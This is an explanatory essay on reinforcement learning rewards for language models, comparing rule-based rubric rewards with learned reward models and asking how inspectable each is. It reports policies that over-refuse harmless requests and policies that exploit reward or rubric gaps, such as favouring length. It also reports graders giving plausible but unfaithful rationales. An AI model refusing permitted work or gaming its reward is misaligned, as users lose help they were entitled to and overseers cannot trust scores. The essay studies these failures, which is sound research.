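# The legibility of rule-based rewards compared with learned reward models

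## What it means to inspect a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score is called the reward. AI developers apply reinforcement learning to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, late in training, once a model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. For arithmetic or computer code, a short program can often compute the reward, because an answer is right or a test passes. For most of what people ask of a chatbot (advice about a job, an explanation of a disease, a refusal that doesn't insult the person asking), no such program exists, so developers need another way to produce the reward.

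Rewards have two main sources. A *learned reward model* is a neural network that developers fit to preferences between responses, and it outputs a single number with no stated reason. A *rule-based reward* starts from written criteria. Another language model, the *grader*, checks the response against each criterion, and a formula combines the results. Advocates claim that written criteria make a reward *legible*, meaning that a person can read the reasons a response earned its reward and check them. The claim is at least partly right, but testing the rest of it requires understanding what a reward does to a model and what a person would have to look at to inspect one.

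### How a reward changes a model

In rough outline, each training step begins with the *policy* (the language model being trained) writing several responses to a prompt. Each response gets a number, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make responses with higher numbers more likely and those with lower numbers less likely. The process repeats over many thousands of prompts. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places this loop last of three stages, after instruction training and after collecting preferences and fitting a reward model to them.

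The numbers matter only relative to each other. In one common variant, group relative policy optimisation, the trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's spread, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. Suppose four responses score 3.1, 2.4, 2.4 and 0.9. Subtracting the average of 2.2 gives +0.9, +0.2, +0.2 and −1.3. Training then makes the first response clearly more likely and the last clearly less likely, and barely changes the middle two.

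The trainer then applies a response's score to every token in it (a token is a word or a piece of one). If a response has a good opening and an invented statistic in the middle, training therefore makes both more likely or both less likely. Under either kind of reward, the policy receives no reasons for the score, and any reasons that exist are for the people running the training.

A reward is worth inspecting because a small quirk that would be harmless in a one-off ranking can become a habit of the finished model. Lambert describes reinforcement learning as a very strong optimiser and calls its typical failure over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, eventually falls.

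### Where a learned reward model's number comes from

Learned reward models for language models descend from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which researchers showed people pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour and asked which clip was better. The researchers inferred a reward from the answers, treating it as a hidden quantity that would explain people's choices. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applied the idea to written answers, with a reward model that predicts which of several outputs the company's labelers would prefer.

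The statistical tool in both cases is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the response the annotator chose, $y_r$ for the one the annotator rejected, and $r$ for the reward model's score. The model puts the probability of that choice at

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability:

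$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would drop to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31, so training would push harder to correct the order. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because both depend only on the gap. A reward of 1.5 therefore can't be read on its own as a grade. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls a reward model a proxy and not an absolute measuring device, and recommends evaluating it by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to.

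A learned reward model is usually a language model with a small linear layer on top. The network reads the prompt and the response, and the layer outputs one number, a weighted sum of the network's internal values at the last token. The standard recipe discards the outputs at every earlier token, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out.

A learned reward model gives no reason for its score because its training data contain none. Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses and a mark on the one somebody preferred. If one annotator picks an answer because it is accurate and another picks the same answer because it is friendly, they produce the same example. If the preferred answers also tend to be longer, a model can lower the loss by scoring length, and only pairs in which the longer answer is not the more accurate one can show whether it is scoring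 length or accuracy. Lambert lists length bias among the known problems of the method. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) claim in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* that a bare score precludes any meaningful explanation. That seems right about the output but less obviously right about the network that produces it, and Zhang and colleagues themselves built a reward model whose score breaks down into features that people can name.

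### Written criteria, and two early attempts

The alternative to a learned reward model is to write down what the reward depends on. A *criterion* is one statement that a response either satisfies or does not, for example that it contains a short apology. A set of criteria, often weighted, is a *rubric*. The grader's decision on a criterion is a *verdict*, and *aggregation* combines the verdicts into one reward. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say a rubric should state its criteria in natural language, organise them explicitly, keep them independent of each other, and word them so that separate graders can reproduce the check. At the finest level of detail, each criterion is a yes-or-no proposition, and the grader does not judge degree.

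DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow on 23 rules, including bans on threatening statements and financial advice. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, had people try to get the chatbot to break a particular rule and then report whether it had. They used those labels to train a rule model that estimates the probability that a dialogue violates a given rule. The reward added a preference model's score to the average of the rule scores, after rescaling each, along with some programmatic terms for validity and conciseness. People wrote the rules and supplied the labels, but a learned network applied the rules during training.

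In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with a language model's judgments. They wrote 16 general principles, drew one at random for each comparison, and had the model choose the response that fitted it better. They then trained a preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. This learned reward model alone supplied the reward during reinforcement learning, so the principles affected the reward only through the labels. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) object that such general principles leave the grading model a great deal of discretion over what counts as harmful. The OpenAI method they propose instead feeds narrower criteria directly into the reward.

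### Five questions for an inspector

In an *audit*, someone who can report a fault checks what a reward favours. The auditor can ask five questions about any reward, learned or rule-based.

1. Which criteria count, and for how much? For Sparrow the 23 rules are public. For Constitutional AI the principles are public too, but each comparison used only one of them, and a score from the finished preference model blends them in proportions that nobody wrote down.

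2. How did the grader judge each criterion? The answer includes who or what the grader was and how sure it was. Glaese and colleagues report that their raters did not always agree on whether Sparrow had broken a rule, so the rule model learned from labels that already contained disputes.

3. On what evidence? A grader with nothing but the response in front of it cannot know whether a citation is real. Sparrow displayed passages from the web next to its answers, which helped raters to verify claims, and even so Glaese and colleagues found that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether the evidence supported a statement.

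4. How did the verdicts become one number? Take invented scores: a response keeps 22 of Sparrow's rules with probability 0.99 each and the remaining rule with probability 0.05. The plain mean, which Glaese and colleagues used in reinforcement learning, gives 0.95. The geometric mean, which they used to pick the best of several responses when the chatbot was running, gives 0.87. A response that kept every rule would get 0.99 under both. So with identical verdicts, a flagrant violation costs about three times as much under one formula as under the other.

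5. Is the result what the designers wanted? Bai and colleagues found that too much training made their model harsh with people who sent harmful prompts, or led it to paste in boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

Unlike the other questions, the question about results can be answered without a readable reward, because developers can sample from the trained policy. But they then find a fault only after the training run, and only if they think to look for it, and the samples give little help in locating its cause. Written principles had a practical advantage here. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of theirs to discourage over-reactive and accusatory responses, and judged informally that the behaviour improved. With a conventional reward model, the corresponding fix would have been to collect new preference data.

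### Readable standards and readable decisions

People who call a reward legible may mean that its standard is readable or that its decisions are. A readable standard is a text that sets out what the reward is supposed to favour. A readable decision is a record of how a particular response got its score, including the verdicts, evidence and arithmetic. A reward can have the first without the second, just as a school can publish its marking scheme and still return an essay with only "62" written on it.

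In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues argue that tens of thousands of preference labels shed little light on the aims of training even when they are public, since "no one can feasibly understand or summarize the collective impact of so much information". Their sixteen short principles are an improvement because anyone can read and dispute them, but nobody can trace an individual reward from the reinforcement learning stage back to a principle.

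Written reasoning at the labelling stage also does not fully show which labels were used in training. In one version of the experiment, the grading model reasoned step by step before choosing, and was then almost always near-certain of its choice. This made the policy drift towards extreme responses, so the researchers clamped the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent before training on them. An inspector who read only the reasoning would have thought a label was near-certain when the training data gave it a probability of at most 60 percent.

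Sparrow's decisions are easier to inspect. Its rule model scores each response separately on each rule, so an inspector can see which rule lowered the reward, but not why the model put the chance of a violation at 0.7 rather than 0.2. Conversely, a model that comments at length on each response without a fixed list of criteria makes decisions that are more or less readable but have no fixed standard behind them.

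### Faithful and plausible rationales

The comments a grader writes to explain its verdict are its *rationale*. A rationale is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing, and *faithful* if it names what actually produced the verdict. Suppose a grader that favours long answers picks the longer of two and writes that the winner is more thorough. The rationale is unfaithful if the answer would still have won with padding in place of the extra substance, even if the winner is in fact more thorough. Reading the rationale more closely isn't enough to detect this. Someone has to change one of the answers and see whether the verdict changes.

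Whether an explanation is sound is a separate question, and one that is easier to measure. Wang and colleagues took pairs of responses that people had already critiqued, had several models choose the better response and explain the choice, and checked the models' explanations against the human critiques. Among the correct choices, the explanation was flawed 26 percent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent for a small open model built for the task. Such mismatches were extremely rare on mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the format, because a model with only two options can guess right without a good argument.

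These rates are rough. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the matching for every model's output, including its own. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, it agreed with the labels 80 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the matching rule. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

One of their examples shows why such a test cannot show whether a rationale is faithful. Two responses explain the causes of the French Revolution. The model correctly prefers the first, saying that both are accurate and the first is better structured. The human critic prefers it because the second contains historical errors. If structure did decide the model's choice, its rationale is faithful but its judgement is poor. A model that chose on length and then listed the historical errors would pass the test with an unfaithful rationale.

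Bai and colleagues had found a similarly loose link between explanation and result four years earlier. Their model's critiques of its own responses were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revised responses were generally less harmful than the originals. For larger models, skipping the critique made almost no difference to the scores. They kept the critiques anyway because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, which seems a weak reason given how often the critiques were flawed.

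### Where people disagree

Advocates of named criteria hold that short statements, each with its own verdict, make the standard and most of the decision visible. Sceptics answer that a language model still has to apply every criterion, so the judgement that matters stays hidden inside the grader. Builders of generative reward models, which write a critique before they give a score, expect the critique to explain the score. Other researchers leave the learned reward model as it is and try to describe in ordinary words what it favours, based on its choices. Interpretability researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, look inside the network for the features that raise or lower the score.

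## The case that named criteria make a reward inspectable

People who build rewards from named criteria often object that preference data can have faults no one notices until training has finished. Mu and colleagues describe a case from OpenAI in which experienced annotators followed detailed instructions to rate responses to safety-related prompts. The researchers added the ratings to a reward model's training data and trained a policy against that model. The policy refused every harmless prompt in their evaluation. Only a third of the comparisons for harmless prompts had a refusal as the worse answer, so across the safety data refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as bad ones. The safety data made up only about 1 percent of the reward model's training data. The researchers found the fault after the reinforcement learning run, and they had to add refusals as losing answers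 and train a second reward model.

Advocates say that written criteria prevent this kind of accident. If the reward includes a penalty for refusing harmless requests, the policy loses reward the first time it refuses one, and the penalty is recorded as a separate term. Anyone can read the criteria before training starts and afterwards see how much each one changed a particular score. Developers can then trace a fault to a specific criterion and fix it without collecting new preference data.

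### How Rule Based Rewards work

Mu and colleagues start from two documents. One lists the kinds of request that count as unsafe, which in their experiments fall under erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The other assigns each kind of request a response type. A *hard refusal* is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A *soft refusal*, meant for someone who talks about harming themselves, acknowledges the person's emotional state and declines to supply methods. *Comply* covers requests that are fine to answer despite touching on a dangerous subject, such as classifying a hateful text.

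Mu and colleagues then break the desired behaviour into 21 yes-or-no criteria, which they call propositions. These include whether the response contains a short apology, states an inability to comply, criticises the user's request or values, refers to a policy or law, or contains unsafe content. They chose this format because, in their experience, language models classify one specific feature more accurately than they rate a response against a long set of instructions.

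Ranking rules specify which combinations of criteria are better than others. A hard refusal must include an apology and a statement of inability, and ideally does not refer to policy. Judgemental language makes it unacceptable. The rules classify responses as ideal, acceptable with flaws of style, unacceptable, illogical, or containing disallowed content.

The grader checks each criterion separately. Its prompt describes the relevant rules, gives a few worked examples and asks for "yes" or "no". Each verdict is the probability that the grader assigns to "yes", such as 0.92. To tune these prompts, the researchers labelled 518 responses by hand (268 for comply, 132 for hard refusals and 118 for soft refusals) and rewrote the prompts where the grader's verdicts disagreed with the labels. After tuning, the largest grader agreed with the labels about 94 percent of the time, and smaller ones agreed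 much less often.

A calculation then produces a probability for each of the five classes, by multiplying the probabilities of the criteria that define the class and rescaling so that the five add up to 1. Together, the criteria and classes give 20 numbers for a hard refusal, 23 for a soft refusal and 18 for comply. The total reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

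where $\phi_i$ is one of those numbers, $w_i$ is its weight, and $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary learned reward model, trained on human preferences about helpfulness alone.

The researchers do not choose the weights directly. For each of about 6,700 prompts, they have a language model write four responses of known quality. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, these might be one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen flaws and one response that gives the user the forbidden content. The ranking rules put the four in order, and the fitting procedure looks for weights that reproduce that order in the total reward. It minimises a hinge loss over all pairs $D$ in which $y_a$ ranks above $y_b$:

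$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_a,\,y_b)\in D}\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

A pair of responses adds nothing to the loss when the better one scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Otherwise, the loss grows in proportion to the shortfall. There are only about 20 weights per response type, so a laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes, and about 300 prompts per type were enough.

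Mu and colleagues can check the reward before reinforcement learning by testing whether it ranks held-out responses correctly. The helpfulness model alone could not separate perfect refusals from judgemental refusals or harmful answers. With the largest grader, the combined reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one in 0.28 percent of comparisons for prompts that called for a hard refusal, 0.51 percent for those that called for a soft refusal, and 1.52 percent for those where the model should comply.

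### One refusal, worked through

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house while the neighbour is away. Response A is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Response B adds, "It's shameful that you would even ask." The table keeps five of the criteria and leaves out the five classes. All the probabilities and weights are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | A: probability | A: contribution | B: probability | B: contribution |
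|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology | +0.8 | 0.98 | +0.78 | 0.97 | +0.78 |
| States inability to comply | +1.5 | 0.99 | +1.49 | 0.98 | +1.47 |
| Judgemental language | −2.0 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.92 | −1.84 |
| Refers to a policy or law | −0.5 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Disallowed content | −4.0 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Sum of the criteria | | | 2.17 | | 0.32 |
| Helpfulness model | | | 0.60 | | 1.10 |
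| Total reward | | | 2.77 | | 1.42 |

An inspector who wants to know why B scored badly can look through the contributions to its score and find −1.84 for judgemental language. That criterion accounts for 1.80 of the 1.85 points that separate the two responses before the helpfulness score is added. The inspector can then read B and decide whether the verdict was right, as it clearly was here. If the grader had given 0.92 to response A, the grader prompt for that criterion would be at fault, and the researchers could rewrite it and test it again on the 518 labelled responses. If the verdict were right but the penalty too small to matter, the weights would be at fault. If B had a defect that the table doesn't list, someone would need to write a new criterion. Mu and colleagues also point out that a better grader prompt takes effect on all the data immediately, whereas improved instructions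 to annotators may mean discarding ratings and collecting them again.

The fitting step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. With all the weights at zero, only the helpfulness scores would count, so B would beat A by 0.5 and the pair would contribute a loss of 1.5. With the weights in the table, A leads by 1.35, so the loss is zero.

The real record is slightly harder to read because judgemental language also raises the probability of the "unacceptable" class and lowers that of the "ideal" class. Those classes have their own weights, so the penalty is spread over several lines. An inspector can still recover it exactly by replacing 0.92 with 0.02, running the formula again and seeing how far the total moves, without a new call to a language model.

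The weights are harder to interpret. The fitting procedure includes the helpfulness score in the total, so each weight depends on what the helpfulness model already rewards. If the weight for judgemental language is near zero, a reader can't tell from the weights alone whether the criterion hardly matters or the helpfulness model already penalizes such language enough.

### What the method achieved

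For the main comparison, Mu and colleagues trained three versions of a policy roughly the size of GPT-4. One learned from helpfulness preferences only, one also learned from human safety ratings (using the repaired data), and one added the rule-based reward to the helpfulness model. Team members labelled the responses without knowing which policy had written them. The F1 score in the last column is the harmonic mean of the other two scores, so a policy can't score well by refusing everything or answering everything.

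| Training signal | Responses free of unsafe content | Harmless prompts answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With the rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The policy trained on human ratings was the safest, but it refused about 15 percent of harmless prompts, including a question about stealing a base in baseball. The policy trained with the rule-based reward gave fewer than half as many unsafe responses as the helpfulness-only policy, and its helpfulness was about one point lower.

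The rule-based reward has a clear lead over the human ratings. Its lead over the helpfulness-only policy is 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 on the two scores, so it is suggestive at best. The test also had only 353 prompts, 70 of which called for a hard refusal. On a larger set of 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, rated 85.7 percent of the helpfulness-only policy's responses as safe, compared with 95.2 percent for the policy trained with the rule-based reward and 98.8 percent for the one trained on human ratings. This supports the claim that the criteria made the policy safer, though less safe than the human ratings did.

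Two further experiments, on a smaller policy, offer evidence on whether criteria are easy to update. Mu and colleagues took a reward model trained on outdated safety data, which led to too many refusals, and added the rule-based reward without retraining the model. F1 rose from 87.7 to 94.2. They also cut the human ratings to 518 responses, the same number the rule-based method had needed, and the policy scored 81.5, against 94.1 with the rule-based reward. They call this second comparison a ballpark estimate because different people labelled the two sets.

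### A rubric for every prompt

One set of criteria can work for safety refusals because a good refusal looks much the same whatever the request, but a good answer to a medical question depends on the question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore gave each prompt its own rubric. It used about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote each rubric from the prompt and a reference answer. Each rubric has 7 to 20 criteria, labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall.

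In what they call explicit aggregation, a grader judges each criterion separately as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is the verdict on criterion $j$, and the weights are 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall criteria. Pitfall criteria are worded positively ("the response avoids..."), so a response earns the points by avoiding the pitfall.

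Suppose a rubric grades answers to someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner. The essential criterion is a warning about bleeding, the important one is an alternative painkiller, the optional one is an explanation of the mechanism, and the pitfall is advice to stop the blood thinner. A response that avoids the pitfall and misses only the alternative scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. A response that avoids the pitfall and misses only the bleeding warning scores 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66. A doctor could object, with good reason, that 0.10 is far too small a difference between an incomplete answer and one that omits the warning. The doctor could do this before anyone trained a policy, using only the rubric and a calculator, which is probably the best argument for explicit aggregation.

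Gunjal and colleagues also tried implicit aggregation, in which the grader reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, and this variant did best. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared it with a baseline trained on the same grader's 1-to-10 ratings without a rubric. The implicit variant scored up to 31 percent higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and 7 percent higher on a multiple-choice science test. Much of the benefit came from tailoring the criteria to each prompt, since a fixed list of generic criteria did worse.

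In a separate test on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, training without a rubric produced a score of 23.9 percent, compared with 31.7 percent for training against a reference answer and 35.9 percent for training with rubrics that language models wrote from reference answers. Rubrics written by people produced 34.8 percent, so on this evidence rubrics that models write from reference answers are about as good. Rubrics that models wrote without a reference answer produced only 32.0 percent.

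At 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, 20,000 prompts have between 140,000 and 400,000 criteria. A person can read the rubric behind any one reward, but nobody will read them all, and it is hard to say what the collection as a whole favours. Bai and colleagues made the same complaint about preference labels, and written principles were supposed to solve it. Gunjal and colleagues make individual decisions readable, at least in the explicit variant, but they give up the short, readable standard that Mu and colleagues had.

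### Rules extracted from preferences

Other researchers try to recover a short list of criteria from preference data. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, took 256 comparisons from a public dataset and asked DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, to explain why the preferred response won. They then used it to extract rule-like statements from each explanation and merge the duplicates, which left 25 rules, such as clearing up a user's misconception before offering a solution. During training, a small language model answers yes or no for each rule. The fraction of rules satisfied is rescaled and added to a learned reward model's score.

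On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares two answers, Wang and Xiong's policy beat GPT-4 Turbo 21.6 percent of the time after a correction for length. The best baseline, which used the same learned reward model without the rules, won 16.8 percent of the time. Most of the other gains were smaller. In longer training, the win rate on the training distribution held steady for the policy trained with the rules. It fell for every baseline except the one tuned to control length.

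Wang and Xiong report how often each rule in the published list, taken alone, picks the response that the dataset prefers. The rates range from 67 to 86 percent, and the two lowest are for the two rules that ask for brevity. Someone who read that before training would have reason to suspect that the data, and any reward model fitted to them, are biased towards longer answers.

However, the grader applied more than the listed rules. Its prompt told it to answer "yes" only if the response satisfied the rule and did so concisely. A "no" under the rule about misconceptions could therefore mean that the response ignored the misconception or only that it was wordy, and the record doesn't show which. The extra instruction also matters. In two variants that removed the conciseness wording, the rescaling of the rule score or both, the win rate fell to 14.5 and 16.5 percent, slightly below the best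 baseline. Anyone who audits such a reward has to read the grader's prompt as well as the rules.

The Auto-Rubric method in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a check to the extraction step. For each comparison, a language model proposes a rubric, and a grader uses it to choose between the two responses. If the grader picks the wrong one, the model revises the rubric and tries again, up to ten times. A second procedure then selects rubrics that differ in meaning from those already chosen and stops when new ones only repeat them. After 70 comparisons, this procedure had kept about 60 criteria, which Xie and colleagues grouped under five headings, including factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, and clarity.

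With this rubric, built from 70 comparisons, the open model Qwen3-8B identified the better response 80.9 percent of the time on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. A learned reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million comparisons, scored 78.2 percent. Qwen3-8B scored 74.4 percent with no rubric, so the grader had most of this ability without the rubric. With a general-purpose grading prompt that people had written for another benchmark, it scored 78.9 percent. The grader also voted ten times per question. The best learned reward model in the comparison scored 86.5 percent.

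Xie and colleagues then removed each of the five headings in turn and measured the drop in accuracy. Removing clarity and structure lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, and removing factual accuracy lowered it by 4.4. These results are useful to an inspector, but they describe only the rubric's average effect. The grader reads all five headings and returns one overall preference, so a single decision has no breakdown like the one Mu and colleagues' formula provides.

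### How the papers word the claim

Mu and colleagues are the most careful. In their abstract they claim "greater control, accuracy and ease of updating", but not interpretability. Their experiments on safety, over-refusal and outdated data test those claims reasonably directly, although the evidence on ease of updating comes partly from their own report of how long repairs took.

Later papers make stronger claims. Gunjal and colleagues call rubrics "a scalable and transparent alternative to opaque reward modeling". They also concede that explicit weights are more interpretable than the implicit variant that scored best, and they leave the choice to practitioners. Scale AI, where they did the work, published a summary for a wider audience that calls the method a "more transparent, interpretable approach to post-training" but also advises trusting a capable grader's overall judgement over a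 formula. Xie and colleagues describe a "transparent, auditable alternative to black-box neural reward models". Wang and Xiong write in an appendix on broader impacts that their framework's interpretability "enhances transparency" and lets researchers scrutinise how a model is aligned.

By 2026 the claim had become standard in surveys. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) states that the weighted sum enables "interpretable, controllable, and multi-dimensional reward computation". *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a broader survey of reward models, states that explicit criteria make a reward "easier to audit", but warns that policies may exploit gaps in a rubric, so a higher score may not mean a better response.

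The experiments behind these statements mostly measure how well the trained policies perform, or how often a grader agrees with people's preferences. A reward could do well on both and still be impossible to inspect. A direct test would plant a fault in a reward, give one group of people the criteria and verdicts and another group only the scores, and compare how many in each group find it. The papers that claim rewards with named criteria are inspectable infer this from the form of the reward. That argument is good when a formula combines separate verdicts, and weaker when a grader reads the whole rubric and returns one number.

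The closest thing to a demonstration comes from a small training experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a software framework for grading with rubrics. *Autorubric* used 402 prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on four-fifths of them, kept the rest for validation, and tracked each criterion separately. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data and then declined. Scores on the individual criteria showed that style, phrasing and format had improved most, while some content and factual criteria remained unmet. A single reward curve would have shown only the rise and the decline. The paper describes rubric rewards as "interpretable but not deterministically verifiable", meaning that a person can read them but no program can prove a verdict right.

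### What the advocates concede

Mu and colleagues applied their method where people can split the desired behaviour into explicit, easily judged statements, and they say this would be harder for something like a high-quality essay. They therefore use criteria to enforce what a grader can check and a learned helpfulness model to handle what is hard to put into words. AutoRule also combines the two. Its 25 rules together can move the reward by 10 points, or 0.4 points per rule, and a learned reward model supplies the rest.

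The learned term can sometimes be removed. In one experiment, Mu and colleagues dropped it for the safety prompts, so the criteria alone determined the reward there. Over-refusals rose slightly, and F1 dropped from 94.1 to 92.7. That seems a small loss for a reward with no unexplained number in it, and anyone who cares mainly about inspection might accept it. But the helpfulness model still scored all the ordinary prompts, which are most of what a chatbot receives.

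When the helpfulness model remains in the sum, it limits what an inspector can conclude from the criteria. In the worked example, it scored the scolding refusal 0.5 higher, and the table doesn't explain why. If the difference had been 2.0, the scolding refusal would have earned the higher total, even with every verdict correct and every weight as published. The fitting step is meant to prevent this, and it nearly always did on held-out responses, but those came from the same synthetic recipe as the responses used for fitting. A policy in training will produce other responses. If the helpfulness model overrates one of them by enough, an inspector will be able to see how much the criteria took off its score, but not why it won.

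## The case that the reasons stay inside the grader

In the invented refusal example, an inspector could see that judgemental language lowered response B's reward by 1.84 points. Sceptics ask how the grader arrived at its 0.92 probability that the response contained judgemental language. A written criterion affects training only through a judgement of whether each response meets it, and in a rule-based reward a large language model makes that judgement. The grounds for it lie in billions of weights that nobody can read, as they do in a learned reward model. If two graders can reach different verdicts on the same response under the same criterion, the criterion's wording doesn't determine the reward, and someone who has read only the wording doesn't yet know what training will favour.

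A learned reward model and the grader in Rule Based Rewards are also both language models whose last layer produces a number. That number is a score in the reward model and the probability of "yes" in the grader. On the sceptical view, the opacity has moved from the reward model to the grader.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares training AI on written principles with applying the law. Anyone can read a statute, but its effect on a case depends on how a judge interprets it. Courts limit that discretion through precedent, appeals and accepted methods of interpretation, which have no counterpart in training on written principles. Under a rule such as "minimize harm", a model might count only physical harm in one case and include reputational damage in the next. The researchers think developers can reduce this problem.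 When they rewrote ambiguous rules or told a panel of model judges how to interpret them, the judges became significantly more consistent on 5,000 scenarios taken from real chatbot conversations.

### Two criteria that leave the grader room

Mu and colleagues wrote narrow criteria to limit the grader's discretion, but some discretion remains. They define a response as judgemental if it "criticizes the user's request or their moral or ethical values". Their example, "That request is reprehensible", clearly fits, but one of their sample responses is harder to classify. When a user asked how to make a bomb, the policy trained only on helpfulness apologised, declined, and offered to help with "something that doesn't threaten people's safety and lives". Mu and colleagues label this a bad, judgemental refusal. Some readers would agree that the last phrase scolds the user, others would call it a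 plain statement of limits, and the definition supports either reading.

A response counts as helpful if it is complete and accurate. To apply this criterion, the grader must already know the right answer and how much detail counts as complete. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, a summary for a general audience, simplifies the criterion to "maximally helpful for the user". To apply that version, the grader must make much the same judgment as a reward model trained on helpfulness preferences.

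Because the grader returns only a probability, its output doesn't show how it resolved any ambiguity. An inspector who disagrees with a probability of 0.92 has the definition and the number, but no rationale connecting them.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish *constitutive* from *presupposing* criteria in *QUBRIC*, a method for designing prompts and rubrics together. A criterion is constitutive if the grader can apply it using only the criterion and the response, for example "the response explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding". It is presupposing if it leaves the grader to work out what would satisfy it, for example by requiring a "scientifically accurate explanation". They describe this as a spectrum. "Contains a short apology" is near the constitutive end, "complete and accurate" is near the other, and "judgemental" is somewhere in between.

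### The same criteria under four graders

Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on the same written criteria. The largest was comparable in size to GPT-4. The other three used roughly 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001 percent of its effective training compute. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the researchers' own labels, for all 21 criteria together and for five of them separately.

| Criterion | Smallest | Small | Medium | Largest |
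|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 21 | 43.8% | 68.1% | 74.8% | 93.6% |
| Threatening language | 2.9% | 97.6% | 97.7% | 99.6% |
| States inability to comply | 5.6% | 94.4% | 29.1% | 98.3% |
| Adds content beyond a brief refusal | 91.7% | 8.2% | 10.1% | 88.8% |
| Judgemental language | 77.2% | 87.3% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| Complete and accurate response | 37.0% | 61.8% | 64.6% | 82.9% |

The smallest grader does worse on average than a coin toss, probably because it gives nearly the same answer whatever the response contains. For 14 of the 21 criteria, its accuracy and that of the next larger grader add up to roughly 100 percent, as they would if one answered "yes" to almost everything and the other "no". Accuracy does not rise steadily with size either. The medium grader, for example, scores 29 percent on statements of inability. Someone reading the criteria could not predict any of this.

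The gaps may be somewhat exaggerated, because Mu and colleagues tuned the grader prompts by hand against this same set of labelled responses and used the largest grader for their main results. The smaller graders might have done better with prompts written for them.

The differences between graders also affect the total reward. With the smallest grader, the total reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one in 5.2 percent of comparisons for hard refusals, 23.2 percent for soft refusals and 32.7 percent where the model should comply. With the largest, none of these rates exceeded about 1.5 percent. The 5.2 percent is surprisingly low for a grader that gets most verdicts wrong. The fitting step probably compensates, because if a grader always gives "yes" a high probability but a slightly higher one when "yes" is correct, a large weight can amplify the difference. The weights would then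 partly reflect the quirks of the grader, which is another reason not to read them as a statement of what matters.

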